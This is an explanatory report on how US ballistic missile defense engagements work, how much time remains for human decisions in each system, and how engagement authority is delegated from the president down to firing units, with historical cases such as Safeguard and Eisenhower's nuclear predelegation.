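# Engagement Authority and Human Control in Automated Ballistic Missile Defense

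## How a missile defense engagement works and where people enter it

Ballistic missile defense is the use of satellites, radars and interceptor missiles to destroy an attacking ballistic missile, or the warhead it carries, before it lands. A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts under gravity along an arc that ends at its target. Missile defense depends on the regularity of this arc, which lets a computer that has measured part of it calculate the rest, including roughly where the warhead will come down. Because the defense has only minutes or seconds to work, engineers since the 1950s have given computers most of the tracking and aiming, while commanders have kept some part of the decision to fire. Which part they keep varies a good deal from system to system.

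A ballistic missile's flight has three phases, according to the U.S. Army field manual *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023). The boost phase runs from launch until the engines burn out. In the midcourse phase, the reentry vehicle, the shell that protects the warhead during reentry, separates from the booster and coasts through space. It can coast for up to 35 minutes if the missile is intercontinental. In the terminal phase, it falls back through the atmosphere, which takes a long-range warhead a minute or two. The Army also classifies missiles by range: short-range up to 1,000 kilometers, medium-range up to 3,000, intermediate-range up to 5,500, and intercontinental beyond that.

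Four American weapon systems fire the interceptors. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) protects the United States against a small number of intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles, hitting them in midcourse with interceptors based in Alaska and California. Aegis is the combat system of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and has a land version called Aegis Ashore. Its Standard Missile-3 interceptors defend wide regions against missiles of short range or longer, mostly by hitting them in midcourse. Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is a truck-mounted Army system that defends an area against mainly medium-range missiles in the terminal phase, both inside and above the atmosphere. Patriot, which is also mobile, defends individual sites such as ports and airfields against aircraft and against shorter-range ballistic missiles in their terminal phase.

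Two further systems connect these. C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications) merges data from many sensors into one picture for commanders around the world. It handles battle management, which means planning, sharing tracks and coordinating between weapons, and the U.S. Army states that it is not a fire control system. Fire control is the software, consoles and crew that turn sensor data into a firing solution and launch interceptors. The Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS) is part of fire control. It is replacing Patriot's own command posts so that the Army's air defense radars and launchers can work as one network.

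### One engagement, step by step

When an intercontinental missile is fired at the United States, the initial detection and alert are almost entirely automated. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust, and a ground center turns their data into an alert that gives the estimated launch point, the time, the type of missile and a first prediction of where it will land.

Radars then take over tracking. A track is the computed position, speed and predicted path of one object. The curve of the Earth eventually blocks each ground radar's view, so several radars must follow the missile in turn while software combines their tracks into one. People are involved beforehand, when sensor managers choose where the forward radars will look from a set of prepared search plans.

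In midcourse, a warhead usually travels with the spent booster, fragments and perhaps decoys. Software first sorts these objects roughly into those that resemble a reentry vehicle and those that resemble a fuel tank or debris, a step the Army calls classification. Picking out the warhead itself, called discrimination, is harder. The AN/TPY-2, a transportable Army radar often placed close to the enemy's launch sites, normally classifies objects without an operator. But it cannot tell warhead from debris for missiles bound for the United States, because of where it stands relative to the point at which the two separate. Engineers have struggled with discrimination since before the 1980s, according to *Sensors and Command and Control*, a chapter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. When discrimination fails, the defender has to fire at more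 of the objects. The software's labels also matter for human control, because whoever later approves the shot has no independent view of the target.

The fire control computers next use the track to predict where the warhead will land and check whether that point falls within an area that commanders have assigned for defense. If it does, the computers work out a firing solution, which sets which interceptors to use and when to launch them. Each interceptor must launch within the engagement window, the period in which it can still reach the target. According to the U.S. Army, the software develops the best solution autonomously.

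Authorization requires a person to act. The crew checks that the missile meets the engagement criteria, the conditions for firing that higher command set in advance. The fire control director then asks for permission, and an official called the weapons release authority grants it. The permission is to put the system into a "weapons free state" for the current threat, which is broader than an order to fire one interceptor.

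How an interceptor is launched depends on the system and its mode. In semi-automatic mode, a system recommends an engagement but fires only if an operator commands it. In automatic mode, it fires on targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. In the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system, the crew starts an engagement sequence for each threat and the software carries it out.

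No one steers the interceptor after launch. Ground terminals relay updated track data to it in flight. In the last moments, the GMD interceptor's kill vehicle uses its own sensors to pick out the likely warhead from the surrounding objects, then destroys it by colliding with it. Radars and other sensors then check for signs of a hit. Their assessment informs the decision whether to fire more interceptors at the same target. Operators have a say in that decision because they can change the allocation of interceptors at any time during the battle.

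### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for human control of these systems come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the standard meanings. With a human in the loop, the system performs a task and then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, it can sense, decide and fire on its own while a person watches and can stop the attack. Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, classifies Patriot and Aegis as on-the-loop systems. Both date from the 1980s and have an automatic mode for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. They can also return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

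The Army's description is stricter. Trained personnel "must control the release of interceptors", and the Army's fire control procedures exist partly to prevent an automated launch. Given Work's account of Patriot, this seems to be a rule for normal operation rather than a description of everything the equipment can do. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons does not settle the matter either. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Work stresses that it does not require a human in the loop or on the loop.

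### What a person can approve

Both phrases describe where the person stands. They leave open what the person has agreed to, and that can be one of three things.

A human decision can cover a single shot. The operator sees a track, a predicted impact point and a recommended engagement, and commands the launch. Most people imagine this arrangement when they hear that a human makes the decision.

Authorization to engage can be a state in which software is allowed to fire. GMD's "weapons free" permission is a narrow example because it concerns a threat already in view. Switching a Patriot battery to automatic mode is broader because it covers targets that have not yet appeared. This is where Work draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A human chooses the target or group of targets before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target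 after a human activates it.

Human control can also take the form of rules approved before any missile is in the air. The U.S. Army explains that parts of a commander's intent become "pre-defined, selectable system settings". On some systems, these settings determine which areas to defend, how many interceptors may be fired at a threat, how many to hold back, and what other limits apply to an engagement. Staffs prepare several such plans for different likely attacks, and operators pick the one that fits.

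Real engagements usually combine more than one of these, so anyone who looks only at the last keystroke can badly misjudge how much depended on it. A crew member who starts a GMD engagement is acting within a state that someone else permitted and on settings that a planning staff wrote long before. Writing those settings is arguably the most serious exercise of human control, because the planners have time to think and the operator has almost none. But rules written in advance rely on a forecast of the attack. The Army seems aware of this, since it wants subordinate commanders to have authority to adapt when events do not unfold as the planners expected.

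Engagement authority is the power to permit or order an engagement. In missile defense, it often belongs to a commander far from the launchers, and the crew at the consoles can fire only with permission. The Army centralizes authorization but decentralizes execution to avoid delays that would use up part of the engagement window. Automatic mode further separates the authority to fire from the means of firing, because the software can fire without anyone pressing a button.

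### Safeguard: an early case of the same division

The clearest early example is Safeguard, which the United States built in North Dakota to protect its Minuteman nuclear missiles against a Soviet attack. It had two large radars and, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, 100 interceptors. The long-range Spartan interceptors were meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and the very fast Sprint interceptors were meant to destroy them inside it. Both types carried nuclear warheads. The Army declared the system fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to close it.

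Because the interceptors were nuclear, only the president could release them. Bell Laboratories, which led the design, describes the procedure in *Chapter 12. BALLISTIC MISSILE DEFENSE CENTER* of its program history. Once presidential authority arrived, the air defense command's operations center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, entered a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority. The message went through the Ballistic Missile Defense Center, in the same mountain, to the site in North Dakota.

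That message authorized a launch, but separate equipment had to enable the missiles to fire. According to *Chapter 11. DATA PROCESSING SYSTEM*, from the same history, controllers in the defense center sent a second coded signal to an electromechanical switch in every missile cell. In its safe position, the switch broke the firing circuits and blocked one of the launch-order signals. The president could therefore authorize a launch but had no means of carrying it out. The controllers in the mountain could close the circuits, but the computer issued the launch orders, and it could not launch a missile until the switches closed. Earlier Army nuclear weapons had relied on responsible officers being close to the weapon. Safeguard could not rely on this, and its release also had to be faster than that of any system the government's nuclear weapon safety committee had reviewed before.

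From then on, the computer largely ran the engagement. It identified and tracked the incoming warheads, allotted interceptors, chose the intercept points, issued the launch orders and guided the missiles, sending the radars new commands every few milliseconds. *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD SYSTEM*, written by Bell's engineers, states that apart from the release, human actions were not a sequential link in the system's operation, and that "man is a controller rather than an operator". In present-day terms, Safeguard had a human in the loop only at the start and on the loop afterwards.

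On paper, the commander of the defense center could order the system to hold fire on an individual target, to cease engaging it, or to force an intercept that the computer had not chosen. The tactical director could change the defense mode for the entire system and control the allocation of missiles. Safeguard therefore already had all three kinds of approval: approval of a state, through the release; of rules, through the defense mode; and of single shots, which an officer could add or forbid. It is unclear how useful the overrides would have been, because Bell was describing its own design and Safeguard was never used in combat. An exercise in August 1975 confirmed that the command links from Cheyenne Mountain to the missile site worked, but this does not show that an officer watching a screen could have spotted a mistaken launch order in time to cancel it.

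Bell had arrived at this division of labor twenty years earlier. In December 1955, before any country had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile, its engineers reported to the Army on Nike II, the study that eventually led to Safeguard. Attacking missiles would come in at 24,000 feet per second, and the defense might have to engage as many as 20 targets a minute. According to *Part I. HISTORY OF ABM DEVELOPMENT*, the engineers concluded that at such speeds machines would have to run the entire defense and people could keep only a "power of veto".

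## How much time is left for a human decision

Bell's engineers left people only a veto because the targets would be too many and too fast for anyone to handle one by one. The number and speed of targets limit human decisions in every missile defense, but the time available depends on the missile and where the defense intercepts it. People may have several minutes, about a minute, or no time at all.

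The time available is what remains after the sensors have done their work and before the interceptor has to leave:

**Decision time = (latest useful intercept time − interceptor flight time) − (detection time + tracking time + communication delay)**

The first bracket gives the last moment to fire, which is the latest useful intercept time minus the interceptor's flight time. The latest useful intercept time, counted from the enemy launch, is the last point at which a hit still protects the target. The second bracket gives the first moment at which anyone could make an informed decision. Detection time runs from the enemy launch until a sensor reports it. Tracking time is how long the sensors and software then take to produce a track good enough to fire on, including any wait for the missile to come into a radar's view. Communication delay is the time data and orders take to pass between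 sensors, command posts and launchers.

Decision time differs slightly from the engagement window, which the U.S. Army calls the "target engagement window" (TEW). Both end at the last moment to fire, but decision time can begin earlier. A short-range system cannot fire until the missile is fairly close, so its crew may have a good track, and time to think, before the window opens.

### Four cases

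*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study of whether the United States could stop North Korean intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), gives timings for these missiles. An ICBM takes about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 kilometers from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for three to five minutes, and its warhead then coasts for 20 to 30 minutes. Satellites and forward radars report the launch within a minute.

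Suppose the defense wants to hit the warhead no later than 25 minutes after launch, and the interceptor needs ten minutes to reach it. GMD's interceptors reach about 7.2 kilometers per second, so one could travel at most 4,300 kilometers in that time. If it takes one minute to detect the launch, six more for the missile's engines to burn out and the radars to establish a track, and half a minute for communications, seven and a half minutes are left for a human decision.

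For shorter ranges, elementary physics gives a rough flight time:

**T = √(2R tan θ / g)**

Here R is the range, θ the angle at which the missile climbs, and g the acceleration of gravity. The formula leaves out air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the engines burn, so it somewhat underestimates the flight time. At the most efficient angle, 45 degrees, a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometers flies for about 640 seconds, and one with a range of 300 kilometers for about 250 seconds.

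An Aegis ship might intercept the 2,000-kilometer missile in midcourse, 500 seconds after launch. Its fastest interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, reportedly flies at 4.5 kilometers per second and could cover up to 810 kilometers in three minutes. An interceptor that needs the full three minutes must launch by 320 seconds into the missile's flight. If a radar has a good track at 180 seconds, the crew has 140 seconds to decide whether to fire.

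A THAAD battery, whose interceptors have a range of about 200 kilometers, might intercept the same missile 20 seconds before impact. If it relies on its own radar, it may not have a track accurate enough to fire on until nearly eight minutes into the flight, which leaves about 90 seconds. Patriot has even less time, because its targets fly for only a few minutes and it intercepts them close to the ground.

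The table gives all times in seconds. "Illustrative" marks rows that depend on assumed values.

| Attack and defense | Latest useful intercept | Interceptor flight | Detection | Tracking | Communication | Decision time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM in midcourse, GMD | 1,500 | 600 | 60 | 360 | 30 | 450 | Illustrative |
| 2,000 km missile, Aegis | 500 | 180 | 45 | 120 | 15 | 140 | Illustrative |
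| 2,000 km missile, THAAD | 620 | 60 | 45 | 415 | 10 | 90 | Illustrative |
| 300 km missile, Patriot | 235 | 20 | 45 | 110 | 5 | 55 | Illustrative |
| Liquid-fuel ICBM in boost phase, space-based interceptor | 285 | 220 | 45 | 20 | none counted | 0 | American Physical Society |
| Solid-fuel ICBM in boost phase, space-based interceptor | 165 | 120 | 30 | 15 | none counted | 0 | American Physical Society |

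The illustrative rows show only orders of magnitude. Moving a ship or a radar a few hundred kilometers could double some of these times or reduce them to zero.

The U.S. Army ranks the windows in much the same order, without giving times. It calls Patriot's window very short because short-range missiles have brief flights. It says THAAD's is longer than Patriot's but shorter than those of Aegis and GMD. Elsewhere in the same manual, however, the Army calls the Aegis window "comparable" to THAAD's, because the ships patrol far forward and medium-range missiles do not fly for long. These two statements are hard to reconcile as a fixed ranking, but they make more sense if the window depends on the particular engagement. The Army notes that two ships facing the same missile from different places have different windows.

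The Army concludes that these windows are too short for commanders to work out during a battle who supports whom, so they must settle those relationships before they deploy a system. This matters most when a missile crosses from one regional command's area into another's. If two headquarters had to agree on who was in charge, they would quickly use up even the seven minutes of the GMD case.

### What adds time and what uses it up

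Better tracking can give a crew much more time to decide. The forward-based AN/TPY-2 radars track missiles during boost and early midcourse, according to CSIS. If a THAAD battery received a firing-quality track from such a radar three minutes after launch, its decision time in the example would grow from 90 seconds to 380. The crew would still have to wait for the missile to come within reach, but it could check the track and ask for permission in the meantime. Using another unit's data can also widen the window.

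A slower interceptor has to launch earlier, which leaves the crew less time to decide. If the Aegis interceptor flew at 3 kilometers per second instead of 4.5, it would need 270 seconds to cover the same distance, and the crew's decision time would fall from 140 seconds to 50.

Each second of earlier warning adds a second to the time for a human decision, provided that tracking can start earlier too. If a battery has to wait for its own radar to track the missile, a faster satellite alert gives the crew more time to get ready but doesn't produce a firing solution any sooner.

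Several things use time up:

- **A second shot.** If the defense wants to see the result of its first shot before firing again, it needs time for another interceptor flight and an assessment. With a minute for the assessment, that comes to 660 seconds in the GMD case, more than the 450 available. Accepting an intercept five minutes later would make room for the second shot, with 90 seconds left to decide on the first.
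- **Confirmation by a second sensor.** Waiting 30 seconds for another sensor to agree hardly matters in the GMD case. It would take more than half of the Patriot crew's time.
- **A depressed trajectory.** An attacker can fire a missile at a flatter angle, which shortens its flight. At 25 degrees the 2,000-kilometer missile arrives about 200 seconds sooner, more than the whole decision time in the Aegis case. The attacker pays for this with about 14 percent more speed at burnout, or else with range.
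- **Maneuvers.** A warhead that changes course makes the predicted intercept point wrong. The software must then rebuild part of the track with less time left.

A submarine can launch from close to its target, which, as the U.S. Army points out, leaves less time to respond and lets fewer defensive systems fire.

### Why the boost phase leaves the least time

A boost-phase defense has to hit the missile while its engines are still burning. The American Physical Society estimates that interceptors must reach an ICBM within about two to four minutes of its launch, and detection and tracking take up much of the first minute. For North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, the society's panel assumes confident detection 45 seconds after launch and a firing solution 20 seconds later. For the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, the two steps take 30 and 15 seconds, but the missile also burns out much sooner, after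 about 170 seconds instead of 289.

The defense cannot use all of even that time, because the missile's target is not yet clear. It must intercept a Hwasong-15 within 285 seconds of launch if it leaves Alaska and the northern cities of the other states unprotected. Protecting those northern cities shortens the deadline to 275 seconds, and protecting Alaska shortens it to 260. A missile can also turn toward a different city after launch, so a cautious defense would have to plan for the earliest deadline.

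In the table, the boost-phase decision time is zero because the panel's baseline design uses all the available time for interceptor flight. The panel defines decision time as any extra time after the first estimate of the missile's path. People could use it to check whether the launch is an ICBM, some other missile or a spoof, and whether the defense is working properly. A designer can add decision time, but the system would need more satellites.

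| Attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Satellites keep moving around the Earth, so there must be enough of them for some to be within reach of the launch site at any moment. The area that one interceptor can cover grows roughly with the square of the distance it can fly. The panel's interceptor takes about 40 seconds to reach 4 kilometers per second. Against a Hwasong-15, a 30-second pause shortens its 220-second flight, cutting its reach by about 15 percent and the area it covers by about 28 percent. Against a Hwasong-18, which leaves only 120 seconds for the flight, the same pause cuts the area by half.

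At the panel's estimated costs, the extra 1,500 interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-15s would come to roughly $30 billion to $50 billion. Those estimates are based on a 2012 study, and launch prices have fallen sharply since then, so the satellites might now cost much less, though the number required would stay the same.

Interceptors based on ships or drones have a similar problem because they would usually have to chase the missile from behind as it flew inland over China. Thirty seconds of decision time would take about 120 kilometers off the distance from which a fast interceptor could catch a Hwasong-15. The same delay would leave no safe place to put interceptors against a Hwasong-18 launched from the panel's chosen site.

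A mistaken launch could also be especially serious here, because interceptors fired from ships or drones would fly over Chinese territory, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. The panel therefore wants such a system to distinguish a threatening missile from other events with very high confidence, although the panel's own timings leave no time for a person to check. It acknowledges that better sensors and machine learning might speed up the trajectory estimate, but nobody has yet quantified the gain.

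### How a raid divides the time

Everything so far assumes that people have one missile to think about. In a raid, they must share their attention:

**Time per decision = decision time × number of crews deciding in parallel ÷ number of missiles**

The formula assumes that the missiles arrive together and that the crews divide them without overlap. Crews would have more time if the attack were staggered, and less if they had to consult each other about who takes which target.

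In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. California Insider's *How 44 US Soldiers Defended a Key Base From Iranian Missile Attack* cites reports of 14 to 19 missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said the Patriot crews there knew they would have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds", to succeed or fail, according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*. In Caine's account, a tactical director aged 25 or 26 was the only person responsible for defending the base.

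If that officer had to judge every missile individually, two minutes would allow six to nine seconds for each. Two batteries took part, according to Fox News' *Joint Chiefs chair Dan Caine spotlights 44 heroes who defended US base*. If each had decided independently on half of the missiles, it would have had 13 to 17 seconds per missile. This estimate is too high, because tracking and interceptor flight must have taken up part of the two minutes. With the 55 seconds from the Patriot example, two batteries would have six to eight seconds per missile. This fits Caine's remark, reported in *Trump Said He OK'd Iran's Plan to Strike Al Udeid* (2025), that the crews had "only seconds to make complex decisions".

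Caine's account also shows that some decisions were made before the attack, which the crews expected. A team of five soldiers turned a key that passed control of the missiles to a lieutenant inside the control vehicle, who then waited. When the two minutes began, nobody had to decide who could fire.

A raid of ICBMs leaves more time for a decision. In the GMD example, if ten missiles were launched together and an official considered them separately, the official would have 45 seconds for each. If a single release covered the whole salvo, the official would have the full seven and a half minutes.

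### Do short timelines force full automation?

Software must calculate the intercept in every case, because no one could do it by hand in seven minutes, let alone one. Whether software must also take over the approval depends on the engagement.

The argument for automatic firing is strongest in the boost phase. The American Physical Society writes that interceptors would have to fire "almost automatically", and its figures support this unless a government buys a much larger constellation. Without one, no one would have time to approve an individual shot. But a commander could still decide during a crisis whether to arm the interceptors, and planners could set the rules for which launches the interceptors may attack. Both decisions would come before the launch, when people have more time but know less about the attack.

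The case for automation is nearly as strong when a Patriot battery faces a large raid. Six or eight seconds may be enough to press a button but are hardly enough to question a track, and a crew that tried to question every track could let later missiles through. The case is much weaker against a single missile. A trained operator with most of a minute can approve or refuse a shot, but probably can't consult a distant headquarters first. The lack of time to consult is a reason to give the crew authority in advance, not to give it to the software.

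Aegis and THAAD fall in between, leaving a minute or two for a decision. That is enough for a local commander to approve the engagement and perhaps briefly consult a higher commander. There may be no time for either if the missile flies a flatter path or several arrive together.

In the midcourse defense of the United States, approval need not be automatic, because minutes remain even on fairly cautious assumptions. Officers must use some of that time to confirm the attack, request permission and receive it. Waiting may not show which object is the warhead, because the system's sensors cannot reliably tell warheads from good decoys. But an official can use the time to ask whether the launch is really an attack and whether the defense is working as it should. The defense may lose its chance of a second shot as a result, and commanders can decide in advance how much of that chance they are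 willing to give up.

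## Who holds the authority to fire and how it is delegated in advance

A Patriot crew with less than a minute to decide can approve a shot only if someone has already given it the authority. In the United States, that authority starts with the president and passes through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, senior officers who each direct American forces in one region or for one worldwide task. The rest of the path depends on what the enemy missile threatens. It is short for the interceptors that protect the United States but runs through several more headquarters for a ship or battery overseas.

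### From the president to the firing unit

Weapons release authority, the power to permit a GMD launch, comes from the president. According to *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015), the president has delegated it to Northern Command, the combatant command that defends North America. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces and at that time also coordinated missile defense planning, does not have this authority. Because of the delegation, nobody has to reach the president while a missile is in flight, but someone at Northern Command must still permit the launch.

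An official who has been delegated the authority to fire still needs information to decide whether to use it. Hensley and colleagues point out that satellites photograph North Korea only at intervals, and that commanders in Korea want the same satellites to watch artillery and shorter-range missiles. The first sign of an attack on the United States could therefore be the launch itself. Hensley and colleagues want Northern Command to have its own warning staff. Hensley was the command's deputy director of intelligence and so had an interest in this proposal, but the concern is reasonable, because an official who first learns of a crisis after the launch will probably accept whatever the system recommends.

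Overseas, engagement authority belongs to the joint force commander, who leads all the American forces in an operation. This commander normally delegates it to an area air defense commander, usually the general who also runs the air campaign. In a large theater, the area air defense commander can pass it on to regional commanders and to sector commanders below them. U.S. Air Force doctrine says that commanders should delegate air defense authorities to "the lowest practical level" that the rules and plans allow.

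| Level | What it may decide |
|---|---|
| President and secretary of defense | Who may release GMD interceptors, the standing rules of engagement, and which combatant commander leads when several are involved |
| Combatant commander | Engagement criteria and priorities for the command's region; at Northern Command, the release of GMD interceptors |
| Joint force commander | Which places to defend, and how far down to delegate engagement authority |
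| Area air defense commander | The defense plan for the theater, and whether to engage a target |
| Regional or sector air defense commander | Whether to engage a target in one part of the theater, if given that authority |
| Air defense artillery fire control officer | How to coordinate Army units' engagements; also relays orders and advises the commander |
| Firing unit | Whether to engage a target, if given that authority, and always whether to defend itself |

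The lower rows follow American joint doctrine from the late 2010s. The Pentagon issued a new edition in April 2023, as the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records, so some details may have changed.

The fire control officer links the Army's batteries to an air defense commander who often belongs to another service. One officer sits with the area air defense commander and coordinates intercepts above the atmosphere, so that a THAAD battery and an Aegis ship do not both fire at a missile when one would be enough. Others sit with the regional or sector commanders and handle Patriot. They need a dedicated screen and voice lines, because a garbled order could send an interceptor at a friendly aircraft.

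How far down commanders delegate authority also depends on the target. They typically let the firing unit decide on ballistic missiles but keep the decision on enemy aircraft at sector level or higher, because friendly aircraft share the sky with hostile ones and a higher headquarters has a better chance of telling them apart. Misidentification is less of a risk with ballistic missiles, since friendly ones seldom come down on a Patriot battery.

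Commanders can also delegate "commit authority", which lets a headquarters order a battery to track and target an object, but the battery needs further permission to fire. A joint force commander may pass commit authority far down the chain of command while keeping engagement authority, so that a junior officer does not accidentally escalate a conflict.

### Centralized authorization, decentralized execution

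The U.S. Army's rule of centralized authorization and decentralized execution can allow a battery to decide for itself whether to fire, because the authorization usually comes early. Combatant commanders are supposed to give their subordinates authority to execute before any missile threat appears, within planned guidance and rules of engagement. A senior commander may have given that authority days or weeks before a crew fires.

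The senior commander's remaining role during the battle depends on the mode of control. Under centralized control, a battery must ask permission to engage each target. Under decentralized control, the higher headquarters monitors the battle and intervenes only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or stop two units from firing at the same target. If a battery loses all contact with its headquarters, it operates autonomously, and its commander takes full responsibility for firing under the last rules and orders received.

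The Navy has a similar practice called "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts on the commander's stated objectives and the commander steps in only to forbid something. In *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*, a paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, U.S. Vice Admiral Williams (2011) links this practice to engagement windows that may last only seconds. The admiral's role toward a ship's captain is roughly that of an on-the-loop operator toward automatic software. In both cases the veto is useful only if its holder notices the mistake in time, and an admiral at a distant headquarters is unlikely to notice one within a few seconds.

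### How a commander's decision reaches the battle

Commanders need ways to make their advance decisions binding on people and machines. The most general are the rules of engagement, which define when American forces may start or continue to fight. The secretary of defense approves the standing rules. Commanders can add to them for a particular operation, or ask the secretary for rules that they cannot approve themselves. The rules should normally allow a unit to engage a ballistic missile as soon as it detects one, because the flight path is distinctive, the warhead may be nuclear or chemical, and there is little time. The rules can also give advance permission for weapons to cross a national border.

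Engagement criteria apply the rules of engagement to a particular weapon system. Combatant commanders define these criteria and the kinds of threat they expect. Weapons control statuses, the standing orders known as free, tight and hold, relax or tighten the conditions for firing as the situation changes.

A commander must also decide what to protect, because there are rarely enough interceptors for everything. Staffs draw up a list of critical assets and rank them by how much the mission depends on them, how easily an attack could damage them and how likely the enemy is to attack them. The area air defense commander then works out which of these assets the available batteries and ships can cover. Those assets make up the defended asset list, which the joint force commander approves.

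The list changes during a campaign. In one example from American doctrine, population centers rank third of five in two phases and fifth of six in the other phase, behind air bases, seaports, ground forces and the fleet. That order may make military sense, but it is also a decision about which people to leave less protected. Once staffs turn the list into defended areas in the fire control software, it affects which missiles the software recommends shooting at. An operator who follows those recommendations may never see the ranking behind them.

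Preplanned responses cover what the lists and criteria do not settle. The U.S. Army wants commanders to coordinate and share these responses, along with procedures for adjusting them, before an attack. Air defense plans can also set conditions for "automatic permissions", which give a unit authority to act once a stated event occurs. A human approves the rule in advance, so the unit needs no further human authorization when the event occurs.

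### Self-defense

A unit commander who faces an attack does not need any of these permissions. American commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act, or against clear signs that one is coming. They may also defend other U.S. forces nearby and anyone else the rules of engagement name. This right applies even under a weapons hold order, the most restrictive status. The response must be proportional, but shooting down an incoming missile almost always is.

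Superiors do not delegate the right of self-defense as they do engagement authority, so they cannot simply withhold it. It matters most to a Patriot battery or a ship that is itself the target. It helps the captain of an Aegis ship much less when a missile is flying toward an allied city several hundred kilometers away. Unless the rules of engagement include that city, the captain needs authority from someone else.

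### When one missile crosses several commands

A missile can leave one combatant command's region, fly over another and land in a third. Unless the president or the secretary of defense decides otherwise, the commander whose region the missile threatens leads the defense as the "supported" commander, and the others are "supporting" commanders. During one attack, the same officer can be the supported commander for one missile and a supporting commander for another.

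This rule makes authority depend partly on the missile's predicted impact point, which is only a rough estimate until sensors have tracked the missile for a while. If the prediction moves across a boundary during the first minutes, responsibility for the defense passes to the other command under whatever arrangement the two made beforehand.

Aegis ships and forward-based AN/TPY-2 radars are scarce, and several commanders may need the same one at once. Each ship or radar normally belongs to the command in whose region it is located. According to the U.S. Army, operational control of it passes to the supported commander during an attack on another region. If the attack also reaches the United States, that commander has to support Northern Command, and the homeland mission takes priority.

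Suppose North Korea fires one missile at Japan and another at Alaska. Indo-Pacific Command would lead the defense against the first, and Northern Command the defense against the second. A destroyer in the Sea of Japan might be able to shoot at the missile bound for Japan while its radar tracks the Alaska-bound missile for GMD. If it could not do both well, the priority rule would favor Alaska, and Japan might lose a chance to stop a missile that was minutes away. American doctrine recommends training, exercises and rehearsals for units facing the dilemma of conflicting tasks. These can teach the captain which task comes first, but they do not increase the radar's capacity.

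### North Korea's launches of 2006 and 2009

North Korea's missile tests showed why the distinction between homeland and regional authority matters. In July 2006, North Korea fired a long-range Taepodong-2 and six shorter-range missiles. The Taepodong-2 failed less than a minute after launch, so nobody had to decide whether to intercept it. Over the weekend of July 4, 2009, it launched seven more ballistic missiles, which fell into the sea.

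According to Williams, the 2009 launches set off a debate between the secretary of defense and the combatant commanders. The policy was clear on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for the United States, but not against shorter-range missiles aimed at anyone else. This gap could arise because weapons release authority covered the homeland and self-defense covered American units, but neither covered a missile headed for an ally.

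The head of the Navy then ordered work on a better command arrangement, and the Navy briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff on its views in February 2010. Williams describes guidance under which short engagement times may require the ship's captain to hold engagement authority, but strategic considerations may keep it at the highest level. Williams favored a larger role for the Navy, so this is one service's view of the dispute. Still, the guidance fits the problem, because a captain can act in time but only a government can decide whether shooting down a North Korean test missile is worth the political consequences.

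Later doctrine closes much of the gap on paper by naming the commander of the threatened region as the leader and encouraging delegation to firing units. Commanders still have to decide what the delegation should be in each crisis.

### Eisenhower and nuclear air defense

The strongest historical example of pre-delegation involved nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, the United States planned to stop Soviet bombers with midair nuclear explosions. Its fighters carried the Genie, an unguided nuclear rocket, and Army batteries near American cities had nuclear versions of the Nike Hercules missile. War planners contemplated wide use of thousands of air defense weapons, according to *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) from the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government records declassified.

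In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower began to approve advance instructions for using nuclear weapons, starting with the air defense of U.S. territory. He then moved on to broader instructions that would allow a quick reaction to other kinds of nuclear attack. Eventually the instructions let military commanders and the secretary of defense order nuclear launches in specified emergencies, according to the National Security Archive (2001), which published them.

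Eisenhower approved guidelines in May 1957 for delegating in advance the authority to use nuclear weapons. Early drafts suggest that one situation officials had in mind was a sea or air attack on U.S. territory that left no time to consult, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Apparent draft instructions from the Joint Chiefs to commanders date from late 1959. Records from Lyndon Johnson's presidential library helped show what became of the arrangement in the 1960s.

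Presidents delegated authority to use nuclear weapons most freely when the weapon was defensive and the target was already on its way, which is also the situation in missile defense. According to the National Security Archive, they would authorize almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. They also hoped that their advance instructions would reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange.

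### The case for and against pre-delegation

Speed is the main argument for giving authority in advance, since a battery with 55 seconds cannot wait for a reply from headquarters. Pre-delegation also lets batteries keep firing if they lose their leaders or communications. The U.S. Army expects that an enemy may attack both communications and national leadership, and that a cyberattack could leave missile defense units unable to communicate in time. If every shot needed permission from headquarters, an enemy could disable the whole defense by cutting the link.

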